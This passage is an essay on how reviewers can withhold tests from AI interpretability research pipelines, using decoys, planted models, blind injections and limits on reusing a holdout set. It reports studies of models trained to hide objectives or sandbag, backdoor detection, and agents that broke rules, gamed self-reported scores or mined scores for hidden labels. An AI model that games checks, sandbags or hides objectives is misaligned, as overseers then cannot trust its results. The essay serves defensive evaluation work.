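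The damage would not show up in acceptance statistics. In the example, authors have 65% of their papers accepted whether they explore or write for acceptance, but Liu and colleagues assume that a paper written for acceptance is worth 0.6 times as much to science as an exploratory one. Writing for acceptance therefore lowers the scientific value per submission from 0.65 to 0.39.

As one remedy in the model, an institution pays for careful reviews of a random fraction *a* of submissions. The author's advantage then becomes −0.1 + 0.4(1 − *a*)*y*. If all the other reviews are superficial (*y* = 1), the advantage is negative only when *a* exceeds 0.75, so undoing an established habit could require careful reviews of more than three quarters of submissions. A smaller share might be enough where most people are still careful. Liu and colleagues chose all these numbers for illustration, so the model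 shows how such a cycle could sustain itself but provides no evidence that one exists.

### Has anyone run the direct experiment?

The most direct test would be to reward a research pipeline for passing interpretability sanity checks, then apply different checks it had no access to. A brief search found no such experiment, though one may exist. The case that interpretability pipelines will produce tuned results is therefore indirect, based on the arithmetic of repeated attempts, the alignment studies and the small gaps between the scores of good and empty explanations.

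Some studies come close to addressing this question. *MechRL* (2026) trains an agent to find circuits by removing connections from a model, and rewards it for faithfulness, a standard measure of whether the circuit preserves the model's behavior. The training therefore selects for a visible interpretability score. But the study mainly aims to develop a search procedure that transfers to new behaviors, rather than to test whether the resulting circuits would pass other kinds of checks.

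*SAEScientist-Bench* holds back tests from the agent but gives it no reward. For each task, an agent searches 131,072 SAE features for one that represents a given concept, such as Portuguese text. It can check how strongly features activate on texts it writes before submitting one. The benchmark then tests whether that feature distinguishes the concept in new texts, and whether turning the feature up makes the model produce more of the concept. The best agent scored 92.9 on the first test and 31.5 on the second, compared with 98.9 and 57.8 for the expert features.

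The agents did well on a held-out test of the property they could measure, but much worse on a property they could not measure. A reviewer who tested only new texts would have missed most of this gap. Because the agents received no scores, the gap shows the limits of their evidence, not the effect of tuning. The comparison on the second test may also be somewhat unfair, because some of the expert features came from a public collection people use to steer models.

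The closest match is *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which adapted the autoresearch loop to invent statistical models that an AI can understand. Each model predicts a number from a table of data and prints a text description of itself. In each interpretability test, GPT-4o reads the description and answers a question, such as what the model would predict for a particular input. The researchers wrote 200 tests and split them at random. They gave the loop scores on 43 and reserved the other 157 to check that a description was not just listing answers to the visible tests.

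Over nine runs, the agents produced 467 models, and the gains on the visible interpretability tests carried over to the reserved ones. One model passed 71% of the reserved tests and predicted almost as accurately as TabPFN, a strong existing method that passed only 17%. Ordinary linear regression passed 69% but was much less accurate. This is good evidence that a loop can improve on visible tests without merely memorizing them, at least when there are 43 of them and the models must also predict well on 65 datasets.

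The reserved tests were of the same kinds as the visible ones and used the same AI reader and similarly simple artificial data. They could detect models that had passed by luck or memorized answers, but might miss a weakness common to both sets of tests. For example, a model could pass both sets with a misleading description if it printed a simple formula that matched its predictions on the artificial data but used a more complicated rule on real data.

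A separate evaluation partly addresses this concern. Singh and colleagues gave ten of the new models to AI agents that analyze data, then tested the agents on 13 real datasets for which experts had written reference analyses. The agents scored 8% to 73% higher with these models than with standard tools. The loop had never received a score on this task, which differs considerably from answering questions about a formula. But GPT-4o graded the analyses, so the evaluation still depended on the AI model that had scored the loop.

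The result may not transfer to claims about neural networks. A reviewer can always find the right answer for one of these statistical models by running it and comparing its prediction with its printed description, but has no such answer for a claim that certain attention heads track beliefs.

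## Which tests should human reviewers withhold, and how?

Reviewers who have no known answer to check a pipeline's findings against can train a model with a secret they choose and see whether the pipeline finds it. They can also pick a question about the original model and use the pipeline's claim to predict the answer, choosing one where the prediction would be right if the claim is sound and probably wrong if it is false. Both approaches work best if the pipeline could not have been tuned to the test beforehand.

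Take an invented case. A pipeline reports that twelve attention heads in a chat model detect deception, because they become active when the model is about to say something it knows is false. A score based on these heads picks out 94% of the lies in the pipeline's test conversations. The claim has passed four visible checks:

- The same analysis finds nothing in a copy of the model with random weights.
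- Switching the heads off makes the model lie much less often, while switching off random sets of twelve heads does not.
- Repeating the analysis with new random seeds picks out the same heads.
- An AI model can use the description "about to deceive" to predict which texts activate the heads.

Now suppose the model's instructions gave it a role in every conversation where it lied, such as a salesman hiding a fault in a car, and no role in the honest conversations. Heads that respond to role-play rather than lying would then pass all four checks. A random network has no such heads. Switching them off makes the model drop its role, so it also stops lying. The new seeds and the explanation score both rely on the same conversations, so neither can distinguish role-play from lying.

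### Five kinds of withheld test

The table lists five tests that reviewers could withhold, starting with the one most like the visible checks.

| Withheld test | What is new | Would it expose heads that only track role-play? |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh inputs, written after the pipeline has frozen its claim | The examples | Only if some of them separate lying from role-play |
| Another model | The network | Probably not, because other chat models also play roles |
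| An intervention that the report doesn't mention | The predicted effect | Probably, if the role stays the same while the honesty changes |
| A decoy model that lacks the behavior | The right answer is that there is nothing to find | Yes, if the decoy still plays roles |
| A model with planted ground truth | The right answer is a fact the reviewers chose | Probably, if the planted lies happen outside role-play |

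The least novel test may be the best one to start with. Two hundred new conversations in the original format would show whether the detector scored 94% by luck. The standard error would be √(0.94 × 0.06 / 200), or about 1.7 percentage points, so a drop to 85% would be easy to notice. But the role-play heads would pass this test easily. To detect them, reviewers need conversations in which the model plays a salesman who admits the fault, and others in which it lies without playing a part, perhaps by denying an earlier mistake. If the heads flag 88 of 100 honest salesmen and only 30 of 100 unprompted lies, they are mostly tracking the role. A reviewer could write these conversations in a day or two, but would first have to think of role-play as an explanation.

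Testing another model catches findings that depend on the quirks of one network. The twelve heads have no exact counterparts in other models, so reviewers would have to run the pipeline's frozen procedure on the new model. A failure is hard to interpret, since the claim may be true of the original model alone. The pipeline may also already run this kind of test, as Mechanist does for some of its conclusions.

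For the unreported intervention, reviewers could copy the heads' output from a conversation where the salesman lies into one where he tells the truth, then ask the model whether its last statement was true. The pipeline would record its prediction before the test. If the heads signal deception, the model should answer "no" more often. If they track the role, little should change, because the role is the same in both conversations. A null result would be weaker evidence, since the model may not use these heads to answer questions about itself. A positive result could also mislead, because a copied activation can push the network into an unusual state, as in the three-neuron example. Reviewers should therefore also test the effect of removing the signal.

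The same tests would work for an SAE feature, which reviewers can turn up or down instead of switching heads off.

### Decoys catch a pipeline that always finds something

A pipeline asked to find deception may report it everywhere. To check for this, reviewers could train a copy of the chat model to stay truthful in every role and give it to the pipeline without mentioning the change. If the pipeline's deception score still flags the truthful copy when it plays a salesman, the score isn't detecting the model's lies. This tests only claims about the model's own lies, because a truthful model may still recognize someone else's lie.

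*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested decoys on human researchers. A red team trained five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they hid their true abilities on some tests. The other three were harmless but could have distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A blue team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging. It classified only one of the five correctly and flagged all three harmless models as sandbagging. In a second phase, when the team could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

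The result is relevant to the invented claim because one of the blue team's tools was a probe that looked for deception in the models' activations. The probe correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the distracting habits also triggered it. A decoy with no unusual habits would have been a much easier test.

One decoy is not enough, because a pipeline could pass the test by guessing. If reviewers provide five models and decide by coin flip whether each one is a decoy, guessing has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. If reviewers reveal that exactly two models have the behavior, the chance rises to 1 in 10, so they should keep the number secret.

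A collection of test models can't measure false alarms unless it includes decoys, which are models with no planted behavior. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. An AI investigator makes ten guesses about each model and succeeds if any of them is right. This is a reasonable way to compare investigative tools, but it doesn't penalize an investigator that always reports something sinister.

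Teams in the US program TrojAI built detectors for trojans, which are hidden flaws that someone has deliberately put into a model. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), evaluators ran the detectors in a secure system on both clean and poisoned models, with separate training, test and holdout sets.

### Anthropic's auditing game

When the correct answer has been planted in advance, reviewers can check whether the pipeline found the right thing, not just whether it found something. Anthropic tested human investigators this way in 2025. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe how a red team trained a model on fictional documents about reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The documents described 52 biases in these systems, such as a preference for recipes that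 contain chocolate. The red team then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal its objective. The model also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models.

Four teams investigated the model without being told its objective. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective in 1.5, 10 and 31 researcher-hours. The fourth team could only prompt the model, and it failed after more than 70 hours.

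Two of the successful teams used SAEs. The third, which had agreed not to use them, found the answer by writing the opening words of the model's replies, noticing suspicious terms in what followed, and searching the training data. Marks and colleagues also found that a simple search by meaning could have replaced the SAE in the fastest team's solution. A planted model can therefore show that investigators reached the right answer, but not that they needed a particular tool.

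*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the training on the open model Llama 3.3 70B and released the model and its data. Methods that only prompted the model failed to reveal the objective. One SAE feature became active when the model exploited a bias, but the researchers did not run another blind game, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped anyone find the objective.

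A planted test can be too hard or too easy. If sound methods usually fail it, a failure is weak evidence against the claim. To check that there was an answer to find, Marks and colleagues first confirmed that the model could list all 52 biases when asked directly about the fictional study that described them. Difficulty also depends on how the model was trained. In AuditBench, the investigator's best tool led it to the planted behavior in 87% of runs on one group of models that had learned the behavior from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. Reviewers should probably plant the same fact in more than one way.

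For the deception heads, reviewers could train the chat model to lie about delivery dates without giving it a role, then ask the pipeline what the model lies about. They would know the right answer, but not which heads were responsible. To check the pipeline's choice of heads, they would need a network whose circuit they had built themselves. InterpBench is a public collection of networks with known circuits, and *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on it to test how well AI agents explain circuits. Success on these networks would support the pipeline's method, but would only indirectly support its claim about the twelve heads.

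Even a planted function may not be the right answer, because a network can learn its own way of imitating it. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* describes a contest with small networks trained on labels from a secret function. In one challenge, the winners explained how the network computed its answers but did not recover the function, which they argued would be impractical to find from the network. Reviewers should decide beforehand whether to accept such an explanation.

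### LIGO's fake signal

Physicists have tested a research process this way from spotting a signal to finishing the paper. LIGO, which looks for gravitational waves, had not yet detected any in 2010. Its analysts agreed to let a few colleagues secretly add fake signals to the data and keep the details in a sealed envelope. According to Katsavounidis (2021), in *LIGO-Virgo “firedrills”*, three or four people typically know the secret in such an exercise, and they may choose to add no signals.

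On September 16, 2010, a strong fake signal appeared in LIGO's data. The analysts, who didn't know it was fake, calculated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years. LIGO recounts that they wrote a paper announcing the discovery, an independent committee checked it, and the collaboration voted unanimously that the evidence was sufficient. They learned that the signal was fake when they opened the envelope on March 14, 2011.

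The uncertainty was useful because it gave the analysts reason to doubt whichever explanation they believed. Slides from LIGO (2017) describe them as torn between hoping for a Nobel Prize and going to bed assuming the signal was fake. They had to treat the signal as real because the paper would have gone to a journal as written if the envelope had been empty.

The answer key, however, was wrong. The analysts had concluded that two black holes had merged, while the key described a neutron star and a black hole in a different part of the sky. The team that created the fake had used old software with two bugs. Once the analysts allowed for these, they recovered the right values. Reviewers who relied on the key alone would have marked correct work as wrong, so they need to check their planted facts before they fail anyone.

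Reviewers also need to keep records of the tests they withhold. Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026), in *GW070605*, reanalyzed old LIGO data and found what looked like two neutron stars merging in June 2007. They estimated that noise would produce such a strong candidate about once in a billion years. It was another fake signal, missing from both the public list and the internal records they had checked. They identified it only because the detector's control data still contained a trace of it. By contrast, the 2010 fake appears in a public list, GWOSC's *S6 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections*. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) reports that the analysts removed it from the data before publishing their final search results.

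### Private test sets in interpretability

Interpretability already has a public contest with private test data, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes it. Researchers develop a method on public training and validation data and can check it on a public test set. To get a private score for finding circuits, they upload either nine circuits, the smallest containing at most 0.1% of the model's components and the largest at most 50%, or an importance score for each component, which the organizers use to select the circuits. The organizers then test the circuits on examples the researchers never see. The names task has 1,000 of these private examples, with names and objects that do not appear in the public training or test sets. Each user can submit twice a week.

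One of the private scores measures how far a circuit's behavior is from the full model's, where 0 is a perfect match. On the names task in GPT-2 Small, random circuits scored 0.75 and circuits found by the best methods scored 0.02.

MIB hides the examples but not the tasks or the scoring formula. This can catch memorized answers and lucky fits, but not a weakness in the formula. Other results in the same paper suggest that such a weakness could matter. One method scored an almost perfect 0.03 on the names task in GPT-2 Small. On an InterpBench network with a known circuit, the same method ranked a true part of the circuit above a false one about 81% of the time. The networks and scoring scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but a circuit can apparently reproduce a model's behavior without being entirely correct.

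The Alignment Research Center ran a related contest in 2026. According to its partner, AIcrowd, contestants received the weights of a random neural network and predicted the average activity of its neurons. They aimed to beat the estimate they would get by running the network on a comparable number of sample inputs. This task is quite different from explaining a trained model, but the contest's design is unusually good for a withheld test.

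In the first phase, the organizers scored every submission on 50 public and 50 private networks. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, the contestant marius_binner pointed out that one submission used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones, which suggested that its creators had tailored it to the public networks. The organizers replied that the prizes would depend only on a third set of networks, which they would generate from unused random seeds after the phase closed. Each team could enter up to two submissions for this final test.

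Generating a random network takes almost no effort, so the organizers can make a new test whenever they need one. Reviewers of the deception heads can't make new tests on demand, because someone has to write each conversation or train each decoy.

### What to hide

Reviewers can hide several things about a test, and each prevents a different kind of preparation.

| What reviewers hide | What the pipeline could do if it knew | Precedent |
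|---|---|---|
| The test items | Memorize the answers or fit their quirks | MIB's private examples |
| The kind of test | Select results that pass tests of that kind | The auditing game's second part, about a behavior that the red team initially kept secret |
| The pass mark | Settle for a result just inside the limit | The auditing teams didn't know that the organizers would compare how quickly they made the key discovery |
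| The result | Revise the claim and try again | Taylor and colleagues gave the blue team no results between the two phases |
| The fact that a test exists | Behave differently when it expects a test | LIGO's envelope, which might have been empty |

Hiding the result is probably the most important, because selection pressure seems to come mainly from returned scores. It also costs very little.

Reviewers should also withhold the kind of test they use. If the pipeline's builders know that reviewers always use honest role-plays, they can add honest role-plays to the visible checks. This would be an improvement, but the reviewers would then need a different test.

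Hiding the fact that a test exists is harder, and there may be little need to. LIGO's analysts all knew that a fake signal was possible, which made the exercise fair without spoiling it. Reviewers could announce that they test some claims in secret, without saying which claims or how. Katsavounidis warns that the possibility of a fake can make analysts less keen to search, and suggests limiting such exercises to a short period fixed in advance. The people who run a research pipeline might react the same way.

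### How a test leaks

Publication is the most obvious way a test gets exposed. A later AI model may train on the paper that describes the test, as apparently happened with the published circuit for the names task. The AuditBench models and the Llama replication are also public, so they are useful for developing a pipeline but much less useful for testing it in secret. An agent with web access can also search for the test while it works, without any further training.

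Shared storage can also expose withheld tests. LIGO's data stream has about 200,000 channels, and some record every fake signal. The analysts followed an honor code that forbade them to look at those channels. Reviewers shouldn't rely on an honor code for AI agents, because some agents in the earlier studies broke explicit rules. A technical barrier, such as the separate user account that Chen and colleagues used for their hidden benchmarks, is safer.

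Scores leak information even when the test items stay private, as the recovered labels in the weak-to-strong study showed.

Reviewers' written comments may be the easiest leak to overlook. A comment that the heads also respond to honest salesmen gives the pipeline both the result and the test. Mechanist stores reviewer feedback for later rounds, so a single comment could influence many projects. Reviewers could write a full report for people and keep it from the pipeline until they retire the test.

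Traces of how a test was made can also expose it. In the auditing game, the red team failed to remove some hidden-reasoning tags from 44 of 70,000 training examples, and one investigating team found them. Another team noticed a fictional name, Carlos Mendoza, in one set of training data, searched for it in another, and found the planted documents. The AI model that wrote those documents often reused the name. Marks and colleagues don't think this shortcut changed the outcome, because the team was about to search for more relevant terms. An AI model that writes fresh conversations for reviewers could repeat details in the same way, so reviewers should have people edit the conversations or use several models to write them.

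People can also leak a test. One auditor in the game found the answer within 90 minutes, before most of the team had woken up, so the organizers had to split the team in two to keep the solution from the others.

### The order of work

For the deception heads, a review could go as follows:

1. **Prepare the slow tests.** Reviewers train the decoys and planted models in advance, store them where the pipeline has no access, and check that each one behaves as intended. Taylor and colleagues required every sandbagging model to do at least 10 percentage points better on some test when given a password, which proved that it was hiding an ability it had. They also ran a trial game to look for gaps in their information barriers.
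2. **Freeze the claim.** The pipeline submits the twelve heads, the scoring formula, the threshold, the code and a statement of what the heads do. It can't change any of these afterwards.
3. **Choose the tests and the pass marks.** Reviewers write the fresh conversations and decide, for example, that the score may flag at most 10 of 100 honest salesmen. They also choose the unreported intervention and ask for the pipeline's prediction, which joins the frozen claim.
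4. **Run each test once.** The reviewers run the frozen code on their own machines.
5. **Record the result, including a failure.** They write it down before they discuss it with anyone who works on the pipeline. If the claim fails, they first check the test for mistakes like LIGO's.
6. **Disclose the test after its last use.** They publish the items, the answers and every result, so that other people can check the review and nobody later mistakes a planted fact for a discovery.

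A small slip in this order can waste part of a test. In an earlier LIGO exercise, the organizers revealed the details of the fake signals before the analysts had searched the periods of poor data, one of which contained a fake signal. The analysts found that signal, but they already knew the answer when they did the follow-up checks, according to *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010).

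Much of this procedure is already established practice in some field. Interpretability contests use private test items, and security researchers run detectors on sealed sets of clean and poisoned models. Alignment researchers have restricted information about planted models, and physicists have finished a paper before opening the envelope. Other parts are only proposals: choosing tests that differ from a pipeline's known checks, asking for a prediction about a secret intervention, routinely using decoys for claims about circuits, and keeping reviewers' comments away from the agents. None of the projects described here has applied the whole procedure to a research pipeline's claim about a model's internals.

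## How many times can a withheld test be used?

In the procedure above, reviewers run each withheld test once, on a frozen claim. But researchers will often revise and resubmit a claim that fails, and reviewers who spent days writing 200 conversations will want to reuse them.

Suppose they run the twelve deception heads on these conversations and tell the pipeline only that the claim failed. The pipeline replaces two heads and resubmits, and this version passes. No agent has seen the conversations, but the pass is now a reason to keep the two new heads, and it may be partly due to a quirk of those 200 conversations. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes the same problem in machine learning competitions. Once a team changes its model because of a score, the model depends on the test data, and the score may no longer accurately estimate how well the model works. The withheld test has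 then become a visible check, even though the pipeline has received only a pass or fail result for each submission.

### What a few answers can give away

A short answer can do only limited harm. After one pass-or-fail answer, the pipeline can continue in one of two ways, so it can end with at most two different final claims. After two answers there are at most four, and after *k* answers at most 2ᵏ. This leads to a simple bound on how misleading the final score can be:

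1. Take a claim that nobody has adjusted to the test. Its true score is the average it would get on an unlimited supply of similar cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that its score on *n* cases is off by more than *e* is at most 2 exp(−2*ne*²).
2. The chance that at least one of 2ᵏ such claims is off by more than *e* is at most 2ᵏ times as large.
3. Setting this chance to *d* and solving for *e* gives *e* = √((*k* ln 2 + ln(2/*d*)) / (2*n*)).

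With probability at least 1 − *d*, the final claim's measured score is therefore within *e* of its true score. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proved a more general version of the second step, which covers other kinds of answers and errors. For *d* = 0.05, the bound gives these margins:

| Pass-or-fail answers already returned | Margin with 200 cases | Margin with 2,000 cases |
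|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.14 |

After 100 answers, a score of 94% on 200 conversations guarantees only that the true score is above about 51%.

The bound depends on four assumptions:

- The test cases are independent random draws from the kind of case the claim is about. Two hundred conversations based on five templates would be worth far fewer than 200.
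- Each case gets a score between 0 and 1, and the test reports the average.
- The pipeline learns nothing about the test except the answers.
- The reviewers fix the maximum number of answers in advance.

This bound is a worst-case guarantee, so the actual error may be smaller. Even for an unused test, it gives a margin of 10 percentage points, while an ordinary 95% confidence interval around a score of 94% would extend only about 3.3 points each way. The margin of 0.43 also allows for a pipeline that uses every answer in the most damaging way. But the bound covers only errors from fitting these particular cases, so it doesn't rule out heads that track role-play.

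The margin also depends on the type of answer the test returns. A full score on 200 yes-or-no cases can take 201 values, so ten full scores give a margin of 0.38, compared with 0.16 for ten pass-or-fail answers. If the pipeline must stop at its first pass, 100 attempts can produce only 101 different records, because the pass comes on one of the 100 attempts or not at all. This reduces the margin from 0.43 to 0.14. Dwork and colleagues use the same idea in their SparseValidate method, which limits both the total number of questions and how often the rarer answer can occur.

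### Climbing a leaderboard with random guesses

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how someone could exploit repeated scores without knowing anything about the task. They had in mind Kaggle, a website where competitors predict hidden labels. A public leaderboard scores each submission on some of the labels, and the rest determine the winner. For labels that are either 0 or 1, the attack works like this:

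1. Submit many lists of random labels.
2. Keep the lists that got at least half the labels right.
3. For each item, choose the label that most of the kept lists chose.

Each kept list matched the leaderboard's labels slightly better than expected by chance, and the vote adds up these advantages. With *k* random lists and *n* labels, the vote's score exceeds 50% by an amount roughly proportional to √(*k*/*n*). With 100 lists and 200 labels, it would score about 65% on the leaderboard but still 50% on any other items. The attacker doesn't need exact scores, only whether each list got half right. If the pass mark were 90%, random lists would almost never pass, so the pass/fail results would be nearly useless to the attacker.

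An honest researcher can make a similar mistake. In a simulation by Dwork and colleagues, an analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples (set aside for testing). Each example had 10,000 random features unrelated to its label. The analyst kept features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in training. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set, though no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new data. A pipeline that added attention heads one at a time and kept those that improved its score on a withheld test would be doing much the same thing.

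### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Blum and Hardt proposed the Ladder, a defense that reports only clear improvements. Suppose reviewers choose a margin of five percentage points. If a submission beats the best reported score by more than that, they report its score, rounded to the nearest five points. Otherwise they repeat the best reported score. The reported score can rise only about 20 times, so most answers reveal very little. In the worst case, the error grows with the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*, which is far slower than √(*k*/*n*) when there are many submissions.

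The Ladder seems to do honest competitors little harm. When Blum and Hardt scored 1,785 real Kaggle submissions with a version that sets its own margin, the rankings hardly changed. But *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder has a vulnerability that causes severe overfitting when the test is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) also finds that the number of test cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A pipeline with 50 agents could be like a competitor with 50 accounts, so reviewers should keep one record for the whole pipeline.

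The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues instead compares two scores. Their main algorithm, Thresholdout, could work like this for the deception heads:

1. The pipeline submits its claim, which scores 94% on its own conversations.
2. The algorithm scores the claim on the withheld conversations and calculates the gap between the two scores.
3. If the gap is below a threshold of about four points, which the algorithm varies slightly at random, it returns 94%. The pipeline learns only that its own score held up.
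4. If the gap is larger, the algorithm returns the withheld score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise limits how much any single conversation can influence the answers. In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the test's size, as long as the number that use up the budget grows more slowly than the square of the test's size. In the simulation with random features, Thresholdout prevented the false score of 63%.

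The formal guarantee is not much use for a test of 200 conversations. Even with a budget of one, the published formula requires about 1.4 million cases to keep 100 answers within 0.1 of the truth with 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their simulation and note that the values in the proof are not meant to be used directly. Reviewers could still borrow the idea of confirming the pipeline's own score when the withheld test supports it.

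### Years of reuse by human researchers

Human researchers have reused tests for years, with much less damage than the worst case would allow. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image datasets that researchers had used heavily for almost a decade. Models scored 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the original, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one, which at first looks like strong evidence of overfitting.

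But the ranking of the models barely changed. Each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, so the gap between old and new scores shrank as models improved. If researchers had mostly been fitting the old images, the later models should have lost the most, because their designers had more results to learn from. Recht and colleagues concluded that reuse was unlikely to explain the lower scores, and that the new images were probably slightly harder. A fresh test can therefore give a lower score than an old one even if nobody has overfitted, so reviewers should run a claim with a known answer on both.

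*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions. It found little sign of substantial overfitting, and even among the top submissions the effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions included one competition with only 90 public test examples and another whose data all came from seven people. Interpretability tests are often small too, and a set of 200 conversations by two writers may be more like these exceptions than like ImageNet.

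Blum and Hardt suggest one reason why reuse often does little harm. If people use a test only to see whether their latest attempt scores well above their previous best, they are effectively following the Ladder already.

### When AI agents reuse a test

AI agents can make many more attempts than people, but the most direct evidence is fairly reassuring. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus develop models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modeling. The agents could submit models for scoring on validation data they couldn't see. After as many as several hundred attempts, the models' validation scores closely matched their scores on separate data that the agents had received no feedback from.

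The researchers then replaced the scores with a single bit that told each agent only whether a model had beaten its previous best. The agents did as well or slightly better on all eight tasks. If this holds for interpretability, reviewers can hide the exact score with almost no loss in research quality.

Bertran and colleagues think overfitting was rare because good machine learning methods are easy to describe. To test this, they summarized each improved method in at most 32 tokens, which leaves little room for quirks of the validation set. They then gave each summary to a new agent that had the training data but no access to the validation scores. In 38 of 41 cases, the new agent came within 5% of the original result.

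Agents did overfit when the researchers let them read the validation data and told them to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on separate data. Fresh agents working from short summaries reproduced none of these 38 results, but reproduced 58 of the other 64. Reviewers could test an interpretability pipeline in a similar way, by giving a fresh agent a short description of the pipeline's method and checking whether the agent finds comparable heads.

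A second study is less reassuring because it examined every change the agent kept, as well as the final score. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to improve a program that classifies forest types. The model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, all scored on the same test set. With 2,000 test cases and a rule that accepted the best-scoring change, the final score overstated the real gain of 7.04 points by only 0.43. But 75 of the roughly 390 accepted changes brought no improvement on separate data.

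So reusing a withheld test can leave the final score nearly accurate while many of the discoveries behind it are false. This matters less to someone who only wants a good classifier, but interpretability researchers often want the individual discoveries themselves. For example, a pipeline might select twelve attention heads that together detect lies well, even though three of them contribute nothing.

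Sun and colleagues propose a stricter method, REUSE, which returns only the decision to accept or reject and requires stronger evidence as the search continues. It accepted no false changes, and its real gain was almost the same, at 7.02 points. Requiring each change to pass an ordinary significance test at the 5% level also reduced the false changes, from 75 to four, but with a smaller gain of 6.45 points. Most of the false changes were probably small, lucky gains that a stricter threshold would have rejected.

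Their formula also shows how a small test becomes harder to pass as it is reused. Suppose a pipeline proposes one change per round on a test of 200 cases, with an overall error rate of 5%, half of it allotted to the decision to accept. In the first round, a new version that differed from the old one on eight cases could be accepted if it won all eight. By round 50, after three acceptances, a new version would have to win 36 out of 36.

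*AIRA_2* (2026) is more pessimistic about long searches. It describes overfitting as inevitable when agents use the same validation set both to guide the search and to choose the final result. It also attributes overfitting to agents gaming the scores they report themselves and to bugs that inflate scores. Bertran and colleagues may have had better results partly because a separate program calculated the scores in their experiments.

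It's hard to know whether agents will be better or worse than people in this respect. They make more attempts, can work in parallel, and sometimes extract information from scores in ways nobody expected, as the weak-to-strong agents did. But reviewers can log every answer an agent receives, which is nearly impossible with a whole field of human researchers. They can also erase an agent's memory, though this helps only if the agent starts again from the original claim, because a revised claim still carries information from earlier answers.

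Reusing a withheld test may be riskier in interpretability than in the tasks these studies covered. Bertran and colleagues used validation sets of at least 5,000 examples, and their agents mostly combined familiar techniques. A claim about twelve heads in a model with 1,024 heads is one of about 2⁹¹ possibilities, and general knowledge of machine learning does little to narrow these down, which leaves a lot of room to overfit a test set of 200 conversations.

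### Rules for reviewers

If the pipeline needs feedback at all, reviewers should return one bit and no explanation. Detailed error reports are particularly risky. In the first of two experiments in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), the report of an agent's failures included the correct answers, so the researchers removed the answers before the second experiment.

Reviewers should also decide in advance how many answers they will give, counting every agent and every version of the claim. They can choose the largest margin they would accept and solve the bound for *k*. With 200 cases and a margin of 0.15, they can return seven answers. With 2,000 cases and a margin of 0.10, they can return 52. These limits are cautious, so exceeding them won't necessarily produce a misleading score, but the guarantee will no longer hold.

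Once a withheld test's answers are used up, reviewers should retire it and give it to the pipeline as a visible check, where it can still catch errors. Any later claim needs new cases. The statistical guarantee in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise requires each candidate to be frozen before anyone collects the data for its audit.

Finally, reviewers should keep one test that they never use to choose between candidates. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends judging contestants only on examples whose scores they have never received. Choosing among even three finalists counts as selection, so Chen and colleagues needed a further audit after their hidden benchmark.

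Saving some test cases for a final test is worthwhile even when cases are scarce. If reviewers have 200 conversations, they could use 100 to answer the pipeline's queries and save the other 100 for the end. The final test has a margin of error of 0.14 however many queries they answered. Reusing all 200 gives a larger margin once they have answered more than five.

Some researchers already work this way. *Auto Research for Materials* (2026) let agents search using one part of the data, froze their code, and then tested it once on the rest. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) went further and assembled its final test data only after the agent had finished, so there was no file for the agent to find.

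## Is withholding tests necessary, and is it enough?

A withheld test can take days to prepare and stops being useful after a few answers. Reviewers could instead publish every good test they think of and let pipelines improve against it.

### The case for publishing every check

If reviewers know how a result can go wrong and keep it secret, pipelines will go on making that mistake. A pipeline that can run a published check might find the fault on its third attempt, trace the cause and fix it. A withheld test catches the fault only at the end, and a pass-or-fail result doesn't show what caused it.

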